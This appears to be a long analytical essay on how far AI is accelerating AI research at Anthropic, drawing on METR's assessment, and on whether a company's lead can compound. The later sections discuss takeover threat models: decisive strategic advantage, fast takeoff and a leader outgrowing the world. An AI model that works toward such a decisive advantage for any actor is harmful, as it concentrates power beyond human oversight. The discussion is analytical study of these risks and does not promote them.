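In a METR trial with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer over their tasks when they used AI. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools did better. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they stopped trusting its results. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed many of the people who gained most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents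 at once. The refusals suggest that developers had come to value the tools, but they do not show how much faster the tools made them.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used its survey of 16 employees to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR reviewed the report in May and found the argument inadequate because the survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. But it objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before that.

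By October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to informal Slack polls reported by The Indian Express. That was double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because making an employee faster does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

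The second reason is Amdahl's law again. If AI made 55% of Anthropic's research 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company would move only about twice as fast. If it could write code 12 times faster but couldn't run experiments any faster, the experiments would limit its pace. Employees could therefore report their own experience honestly even if the next model arrived far less than 12 times sooner.

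### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a better attempt to measure the speed-up, based on Anthropic's private data. A small METR team worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They examined staff surveys, benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, headcount and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and Anthropic refused a few of their requests for data.

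METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

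The 1.9 figure depends a good deal on how METR did the calculation. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that drop. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case the company's recent rise looks too steep and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would be a reason to put less weight on the 1.4. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturated, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

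Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that AI had made researchers much more productive. One of the explanations he found most plausible for the jump in benchmark scores in spring 2026 was that Anthropic had brought forward some future progress by building a much larger model, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. METR, which had compute figures that Todd lacked as an outsider, came to a different view. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute at a faster rate, although it too thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

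METR tentatively guesses that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). The same calculation gives about 1.2 times at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 times at the high end. AI mostly helps by assisting human researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

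METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence of a significant one over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. If that is right, it removes one of the main reasons to expect the loop to stall soon. But METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and their agreement let the company remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.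 In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

The redacted evidence probably supports METR's conclusion without making it certain. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. That uncertainty weakens the commentator thezvi's inference from the redactions that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. McCandlish's explanation is also plausible, and it implies that Anthropic considers its methods for speeding up research valuable enough to keep from rivals.

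METR also depends on Anthropic to some extent. It took no payment, but it used free tokens from the company and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. It also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. None of this suggests that METR exaggerated. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and it isn't obvious whether a higher or a lower figure would have suited it better.

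The finding surprised some close observers. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Forecasts that AI would add little to research in 2026 now look too low, at least for Anthropic.

### How the figures fit together

Companies and their reviewers have published several other measures of how much AI has automated AI research. They differ in date and, more importantly, in what they count.

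| Date (2026) | What the figure measures | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to August | Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | From under 1% to 26% | Pistillo and colleagues |
| September | Speed-up in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times | thezvi |
| October | Productivity with the best internal model, as staff rated it | About 12 times | The Indian Express |
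| October | Rate of benchmark progress at Anthropic, against the rate before October 2025 | 1.9 times | Infobae |
| November | Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Over 90% | Pistillo and colleagues |
| November | Agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | 5.7 | Pistillo and colleagues |

The highest figures measure how much work AI does, which is an input to research. Claude can write 90% of Anthropic's code without making the company nearly ten times faster. If coding were 30% of research work and AI made it ten times faster, research overall would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

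Anthropic's automation index also measures inputs. It rates each piece of research work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work is at or above the level "AI collaborates", where agents do large chunks under close direction and people make the decisions and put the pieces together. Claude leads 26% of the work, up from close to zero six months earlier. Todd, as quoted by thezvi, extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year. That projection is bold, because the series is short and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. It also assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to hand over as the recent ones.

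OpenAI's 5.7 agent workdays would increase its research effort almost sevenfold if an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, but the figure doesn't show that it is. OpenAI says it is still working towards an AI researcher by March 2028, so it presumably doesn't think its agents can replace its researchers yet.

Anthropic's statements about its pace seem at first to conflict with METR's. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In September it again found no sustained doubling. Two months later, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled.

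The two statements mostly don't conflict, because they cover different things. Anthropic was describing only the speed-up due to AI, which METR guesses is about 1.7, while METR's headline figure includes every cause. METR also had data from newer models. Infobae reports that Anthropic's system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7, and that METR got a higher figure because it included unreleased models. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is also too wide to show whether the pace has doubled.

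Even so, the public version of the August report made Anthropic sound further from a doubling than it was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two "plausible", although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to KSL, METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

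The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats dramatic acceleration due to AI as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been reached. Anthropic has announced only that it may reach the threshold soon.

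Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was too weak to sustain itself. METR's later finding doesn't contradict this, because a company can work twice as fast without λ/β being above 1. In the slower case from earlier, with λ at 0.7 and β at 1, the pace of progress doubles immediately if AI tools raise research effort 2.7-fold. If effort then stays at the new level, the pace falls back to where it started after one more doubling of the software, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. To maintain the faster pace, the company has to keep adding effort from outside the loop by hiring people or buying chips.

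Anthropic kept adding compute during the period METR studied. The finding that training compute did not grow *faster* than before rules out compute as the cause of the acceleration, but its ordinary growth still contributed to progress. So we can't tell from the year's data whether AI would have kept up the pace by itself. The data do make it harder to argue that AI assistance was too shallow to affect the pace of the whole company. The loop may still slow down without more people and chips, and I would not put much weight on a prediction either way while estimates of λ/β range from 0.4 to 3.6.

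METR's figures also don't show how much exclusive access to internal models helps, because they compare Anthropic with its own past, when its AI tools were much weaker. To measure that, we would have to compare Anthropic with a similar company whose researchers could use only the best public models. Suppose, for illustration, that public models alone would have brought Anthropic to 1.5 times its earlier pace and that internal ones brought it to 1.7. Exclusive access would then have made its research only about 13% faster, and a competitor with the same staff and chips could get most of the speedup by subscribing to public models.

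In staff polls, employees rated themselves twice as productive with the newest internal model as with Mythos 5, which suggests a larger difference, but METR had good reasons to discount those polls. Subscribers may also get less help from a public model than it could give, because Anthropic blocks some requests about developing frontier language models.

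## When does a lead over rivals grow, and when does it close?

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but this does not show whether the company is pulling away from OpenAI or Google, whose research may have sped up too. Faster progress at one company concentrates power only if its rivals do not speed up equally, so the argument depends on how quickly they can catch up by copying, hiring, buying or stealing.

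### Months ahead and points ahead

A lead can be measured in time, as the number of months since the leader was at the follower's present level, or in capability, as how much more the leader's model can do today. For a given lead in time, faster progress means a larger lead in capability. Suppose a company is four months ahead, and capability is measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete. If that length doubles every four months, the leader's model can handle tasks twice as long as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's model can handle tasks 16 times as long (2⁴).

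The gap in capability can therefore grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Before April 2024, the top ECI score rose by about 8 points a year, according to Epoch AI, roughly half of today's 15. A seven-month lag meant a gap of a little under 5 points at the old pace and means a gap of nearly 9 at the new one.

A lead also depends on when the follower gets the tools that sped up the leader. If the leader is 5 points ahead and both companies gain 15 points a year, the follower is four months behind. If both double their pace on the same day, the gap stays at 5 points and the lag shrinks to two months. If the follower speeds up four months after the leader, the gap grows to 10 points and the lag stays at four months. Early access to better research tools can therefore widen a lead in capability even when every rival gets equally good tools a little later.

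A lead measured in months can grow by at most one month per month, even if the follower makes no progress, but there is no such limit on how fast a lead in capability can grow.

Whether a lead in time or in capability matters more depends on the contest. A defender who wants to repair software before attackers get an equally good model needs months. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. In a direct contest, such as one side's agents attacking a network that the other side's agents defend, the difference in capability at the time of the attack matters more.

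### A simple model of the gap

Let *G* be the leader's advantage over a follower in ECI points. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, is

rate of change of *G* = (*k* − *c*) · *G*

where *k* is how strongly a lead feeds further gains and *c* is the rate of catch-up, both per year. If *k* is larger than *c*, the gap grows exponentially. If *c* is larger, the gap closes. The table starts from a gap of 5 points.

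| Years from now | *k* = 0.5, *c* = 1.0 | *k* = 1.0, *c* = 1.0 | *k* = 1.5, *c* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 22.4 |

The gap halves in about 1.4 years (ln 2 divided by 0.5) in the first case and doubles in the same time in the last. If the top score keeps rising by 15 points a year, the gap after three years equals less than a month of progress in the first case and about 18 months in the last.

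Nobody has measured *k* or *c*, and they need not stay constant. If they are close together, we could not tell which is larger even from a long record. With *k* at 1.1 and *c* at 1.0, the gap takes almost seven years to double, and a few good or bad model releases could hide the trend. The formula also leaves out luck and good ideas among the followers. In the formula, a follower can approach the leader but never overtake it, whereas real AI companies often overtake each other.

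### What makes a lead feed itself

AI-assisted research raises *k* only to the extent that the leader's internal models are better than its rivals' tools. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus as making "closing the loop" the core of its business plan. He also reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. That warning only makes sense if Anthropic expects its rivals to be running the same loop, in which case part of the advantage cancels out.

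Revenue can also help a lead grow. A company with the best model can sell it, spend the income on compute and train a better one, a cycle Todd calls a flywheel. He estimated in spring 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

Anthropic's prospectus illustrates this. The company's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, while its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the 2026 spending, about two-thirds, went to training, research and internal use. Customers' payments now cover the cost of serving them several times over, and much of the rest can go towards the next model.

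Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in that year while its compute spending grew less than fourfold, partly because it buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Much of its 2026 income will therefore fund research only in 2027 or later, and rivals can use that delay to respond.

Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay for its compute, while its customers can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year.

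The full size of Anthropic's computing commitment is uncertain because the public prospectus redacts the total. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares two estimates. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. MarketWatch's estimate is higher, at up to $807 billion, because it includes spending that Anthropic may never have to make.

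The loop weakened slightly in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% that quarter, which Zvi considers disappointing for the company. He attributes the slowdown partly to models that users liked less than OpenAI's, and says in *AI #192* that growth picked up again after Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September. If he is right about the cause, a company's revenue follows the quality of its models within a few months. A company that falls behind would lose revenue quickly and still owe the same amount for its chips.

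Some of the leader's money also goes to its rivals. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, up to $120.5 billion for compute under terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It plans to spend another $111 billion with Google. Both companies develop competing models and can use the income to build more data centres.

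Companies that are behind can raise money from investors instead of waiting for revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Investors covered the difference. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* warned that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", mainly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure. As long as investors will fund a company that is behind, revenue gives the leader a smaller advantage than it would if companies could spend only what they earned.

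Secrecy raises *k* by letting the leader keep the whole benefit of a discovery. Its researchers can still use whatever rivals publish, while followers have to rediscover the leader's ideas. Anthropic's refusal to publish the causes of its research speed-up fits this logic.

### How followers catch up

Withholding a model affects distillation more than any other channel through which followers catch up, because outsiders can't distill a model they can't query. In distillation, the follower collects many of the leader's outputs and trains its own model to imitate them, which is far cheaper than discovering how to produce such outputs. Anthropic accuses laboratories in China of doing this to its models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Zvi reported in October 2026 that massive fraudulent distillation had also taken place through a flaw in OpenAI's API, which has now been closed.

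Followers can also use a released model to speed up their own AI research, which they cannot do if the model is withheld. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories use American models this way.

Withholding a model does much less to stop knowledge from leaving with employees. A researcher who changes employers can't take the weights but knows which experiments worked, and knowing which failed may save even more time. After its disappointing Llama 4 models, Meta assembled a new AI team in mid-2025, partly by hiring from competitors. In April 2026, its Muse Spark model scored 154.6 on the ECI, when the best public model scored 157.9, a gap of less than three months at the usual pace of progress. Meta also spent enormous sums on chips, so the new staff can't be given all the credit, but its recovery shows that a rich company can return to near the front within a year.

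Ideas also spread through publications, and sometimes just through the knowledge that something is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable open-weight model, with a paper describing its methods. A company that never announces a model gives rivals no such hint, unless it publishes results that only a new kind of model could have produced.

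Open-weight models help the followers that are furthest behind, because these followers can build on a model that someone else has already trained. The search company Perplexity, for example, trained a version of DeepSeek's R1 to remove its censorship. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its capabilities stayed at a fixed level. A leader that has never published its weights can't reduce this help by withholding a model. Followers would get less help if the developers of open models stopped publishing them, and Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary.

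Stealing a model's weights could close a gap overnight, because the thief would have everything the leader had on that date. Stolen ideas are worth less but may be easier to get. In October 2026, Zvi reported that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, where its staff discuss their work, through weaknesses in third-party software. Keeping a model internal reduces the number of people and machines that handle it, but also makes it a more valuable target, because thieves can't get similar abilities by buying a subscription.

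### Does withholding a model widen the lead?

Withholding a model slows rivals' catch-up but also reduces the revenue that feeds the lead, so the lead could grow faster or slower as a result. Suppose *k* is 1.5 and *c* is 1.0, and half of the catch-up depends on rivals having access to the leader's newest model. If the leader withholds it, *c* falls to 0.5. If the lost sales lower *k* by 0.4, the difference between *k* and *c* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the lead grows slightly faster. If the lost sales lower *k* by 0.8, the difference falls to 0.2, and the company would have extended its lead faster by selling access.

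The delay in buying compute makes it more attractive to withhold a model briefly. Withholding stops distillation at once, while the lost income reduces the leader's compute only a year or more later. A company that expected a decisive breakthrough within months might accept that later loss. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay for its five largest compute deals for about 15 months at their estimated average cost. It could keep a model to itself for a while, but would find it hard to stop selling its best models for good because its compute commitments are so large.

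### How long have leads lasted?

The public record shows many short leads. GPT-4 held the top position on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model has led for as long since, and the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Epoch AI presented the finding in *The Epoch Brief* in July 2026, so the count doesn't include that autumn's models.

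In Epoch's data, the median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks. Epoch counts OpenAI replacing its own model as a change, so a company's lead can last longer than any one model's. The top scores are also close. GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 points and Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, a difference of about a week of progress. The uncertainty range for each score is more than 10 points wide, so it is unclear which model was ahead.

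Google was further back. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro had 155.1 points, which put it about five months behind GPT-5.5 Pro at a rate of 15 points a year. But in October, Google's newly announced Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, although Zvi noted that nobody outside Google could use it yet. By 19 November, the best models from the three companies he compared were within four points of each other on that index. His *AI #195* gives 65 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 61 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. It also reports that the OpenAI and Anthropic models were level on the ECI.

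All of this suggests that, among the richest American developers, catch-up (*c*) has so far been about as strong as compounding (*k*) or stronger. The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers only public models. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.7, was 5 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, an apparent lag of four months. Yet Anthropic already had Mythos Preview, which outsiders estimated at about 161 points, level with GPT-5.5 Pro. The public ranking greatly overstated the distance between the two companies because Anthropic was holding back its best model.

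Anthropic expected its lead to be brief. In June it said many other companies might have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026).

Developers with less compute have had more trouble keeping up. Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. DeepSeek said that its V4 model, released in April 2026, was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Open-weight models lag by four months, which has amounted to about 8 ECI points since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is a larger gap than four months of progress at the longer-run pace would produce. Zvi noted that by mid-November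 nobody had released an open model of the Fable class, although Fable 5 had been on sale for more than five months.

Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China and that this translates into a lead of about seven months. That is a rather modest lead for such a large advantage in compute.

### Is the industry becoming more concentrated?

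Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index. It adds the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so one firm with the whole market gives 10,000 and ten equal firms give 1,000. US authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the index for each stage of the industry, from minerals to finished models.

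| Market | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms or countries |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models, by provider (July 2026) | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Frontier models, by developer (2025) | 490 | 20 |
| Cloud infrastructure (2025) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Frontier models, by developer's country (2023) | 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Frontier models, by developer's country (January to July 2026) | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| High-bandwidth memory (2025) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
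| Advanced chip packaging (2025) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

By these figures, AI companies are the least concentrated part of the AI industry. Akimitsu contrasts this with an economic analysis by Korinek and Vipra (2025), which finds that the market for large general-purpose models has a structural tendency towards concentration. Developers spend heavily on training before their first sale, and they can use the same compute, data and talent for many products, so a large developer can spread its costs further than a small one.

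Both could be right, because Korinek and Vipra describe a tendency, while the index measures the present. The index for developers is also a weak measure of who is ahead. Its 2025 sample contains 164 "frontier" models, only a handful of which can have led at any point that year, and it gives a company with one outstanding model less weight than a company with five mediocre ones.

On OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many models, Chinese open-weight models made up about 66% of activity in July 2026, even though no Chinese model has topped the ECI. Customers often choose a cheap model that is good enough, and large companies that buy directly from a developer don't appear in the data. OpenRouter's figures are a reasonable guide to whether programmers have alternatives, but not to who has the strongest internal model, because internal models aren't sold.

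The trend by country is more worrying for the rest of the world. The United States and China now account for nearly all frontier models, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. Further up the supply chain, the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of advanced chip packaging, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. No AI company controls these stages, so they limit how far any one developer can get ahead. They also let a few governments decide which developers get chips.

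### Anthropic's "durable lead" and Ding's reply

In its essay of 14 May 2026, Anthropic argued most explicitly that a lead over rivals compounds. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements, each of which lets it do more with the same compute. Anthropic argued that this feedback strengthens as AI does more of the research. The essay concludes that an advantage in compute becomes "a durable lead in AI itself".

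In the essay, Anthropic was referring to the lead held by the United States and its allies. It said that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It attributed the small gap between American and Chinese models to smuggled chips, rented data centres outside China and distillation. Anthropic argued that if the US government closed these channels, it might be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

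Anthropic wants stricter chip controls, penalties for distillation and government support for exports of American AI, all of which would help it compete with companies that sell similar models for less. That isn't evidence that its argument is wrong, but the essay is best read as the case for one side.

The argument fits the gap model. The essay in effect claims that *k* is already high and that *c* has hidden it, which would explain why a huge advantage in compute has produced a lead of only months. But the same facts would fit a low *k*, if compute matters less than Anthropic thinks. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how much of Chinese laboratories' progress comes from copying, and outsiders have no good way to measure that.

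The promised lead is also very large for the time available. Suppose the gap was seven months in May 2026. It would reach 24 months by January 2028 only if Chinese developers made about three months' worth of progress in those 20 months, even if they shared none of the leader's acceleration. Reaching 24 months by the end of 2028 would mean they made about 14 months' worth of progress in 31 months. A 12-month lead is much more plausible, because they would only have to fall about five months further behind.

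Closing the loopholes also may not change the balance of compute enough. The essay cites a study estimating that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under stricter controls. That is barely more than the tenfold advantage Transformer already associates with a seven-month lead. The two estimates may count different chips, but if they are comparable, most of the additional lead would have to come from stopping distillation or from compounding.

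In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replies to Anthropic's essay. He first objects to its forecast that transformative AI will arrive by 2028. Anthropic's chief executive had earlier expected it in 2026 or 2027, and Ding writes that people in AI governance have been telling him since 2017 that it was two years away.

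His second objection is that technologies spread slowly. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found much slower adoption. Electricity took several decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications and logistics. He also doubts that China would be better at adoption, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a lead of a few months matters little, and the disadvantages of chip controls, such as pushing China to build its own chip industry, matter more.

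Ding doesn't directly address the claim that compute compounds into a lasting lead. He accepts that AI improving itself could make this technology different, but answers with a single example. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand spent every Friday, for a time, cleaning up the AI's output. This is a fair warning about large organisations, but a weaker answer for an AI company, which can give a new model to its own researchers without waiting for the rest of the economy, and for software security, where Firefox's results came within weeks. His argument is better evidence that a lead would be slow to change the balance of power between countries than that the lead would not grow.

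### How large a lead would be decisive?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. He argued that whether one project gets this advantage depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, a period he called the takeoff, and on how much time separates the leading project from the next.

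A project with a two-month lead would finish a week-long takeoff before the second project started. In a takeoff lasting decades, followers would have time to copy what works, and several projects would probably go through it together. Bostrom thought that a takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome. Leads among the top American companies are now measured in weeks or a few months, so the takeoff would have to be extremely fast for the leader to finish before a rival starts.

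Those who hold such an advantage also do not always use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world. It might not have been able to, since it had few bombs at first and a war against the Soviet Union would have been devastating.

In his 2019 essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a slow takeoff could produce a decisive advantage. He drew on the industrial era, when growth was gradual and shared by many countries, yet an army with technology a few decades newer than its opponent's would usually have won. If progress becomes much faster, a much shorter lead would give the same technological advantage.

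A four-month lead like today's would equal 30 years of industrial-era progress only if technology advanced 90 times as fast as it did then. A lead of one to two years, which Anthropic hopes for, would require progress 15 to 30 times as fast. The historical analogy is also selective. European states conquered distant societies whose weapons were much older, but Britain never came to dominate France or Germany, which copied its industry and traded with it. AI companies that publish, sell to the same customers and hire each other's staff look more like Britain and Germany than like Europe and the societies it conquered.

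Forethought has studied how one country could outgrow the rest of the world without war. Being first isn't enough under ordinary exponential growth. If two economies follow the same path a year apart, each growing by 3% a year, the leader stays 3% larger. But if the growth rate itself keeps rising, as it might once AI can do most work, the same one-year lead makes the leader larger and larger relative to the follower.

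To see why, suppose that output is proportional to 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of years until growth would become infinite on paper, and that the follower stays exactly one year behind the leader. When the leader has ten years to go, its economy is 10% larger than the follower's. With one year to go, it is twice as large, and with one month to go, it is 13 times as large. As with months and points, the lead stays the same in time but grows in size.

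Forethought treated it as a serious possibility that a country leading in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. But growth would have to keep accelerating for a long time, in factories and power plants as well as in software, and followers would have to be unable to shorten their lag by importing machines or copying designs. The leader would also be tempted to sell its technology to other countries, since it could earn a great deal by doing so. In a July 2026 essay for Epoch AI, JS Denain and Anson Ho criticised predictions of rapid technological transformation for assuming that better AI is enough, without analysing how hard the new technologies would be to build. Forethought's scenario is open to the same criticism, because a country can't outgrow the world with software alone if it has to wait years for each new power station.

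## What can an institution do with such models besides AI research?

Besides AI research, Kwon and Casper expect companies to use internal models to study their users' behaviour in detail, tune the algorithms that keep people online, and plan strategy with data that no competitor has. They quote Elon Musk's plan for Grok to read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, and match users with content they are likely to find interesting.

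An institution could use such models to run itself better, to take markets from its rivals, or to get its way by breaking into computers and changing people's minds. Claims about the first two uses still rest mostly on argument, but researchers published good measurements of break-ins and persuasion in 2026.

### An organisation staffed by copies

Large organisations are slow partly because knowledge gets lost on the way up. If every manager supervises eight people, a company of 200,000 needs six levels of staff below its chief executive, and a report from the bottom passes through five managers before it reaches the top. If each manager passes on 80% of what matters, only about a third arrives (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Instructions lose detail on the way down in the same way.

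Employees also have their own aims. A manager may want a bigger team, and an engineer may prefer an interesting problem to a profitable one. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, after the principal, who wants the work done, and the agent, who does it and knows more about it. A company can check the work, but checking takes time that people could spend on something else. As a company grows, it spends a growing share of its effort on managing itself.

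*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a hypothetical company without these limits. AI systems fill every job, including the chief executive's, and can do anything a person can. The company pays once to train an outstanding engineer, then runs as many copies as it has compute for. It can also copy a whole team that works well together. Copies of the chief executive replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and handle every negotiation. They pass what they learn to a central model through written summaries, through the internal numbers that a network computes before it produces words, or through direct changes to the central model's weights.

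The central model would also have far more time to think than any human executive. The essay suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on compute for it, because one good decision could be worth billions. For instance, it could simulate how regulators would respond to a takeover and compare a thousand alternatives. The extra thinking would help less if the simulations were poor. A chess program improves with more thinking time because the rules determine exactly what each move does, but no such rules exist for how a regulator will respond.

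Copying would relax some of the ordinary limits more than others. It would nearly eliminate the cost of hiring and training, because a copy starts with everything the original knew. It would probably also reduce the loss of information, since a model can read far more reports than a person. But the more ambitious methods of merging what the copies have learned are still speculative. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, each agent sent only about three messages per hour. The agents were also working on a single problem with a computer to check the answer, which is much easier to coordinate than a company with hundreds of products.

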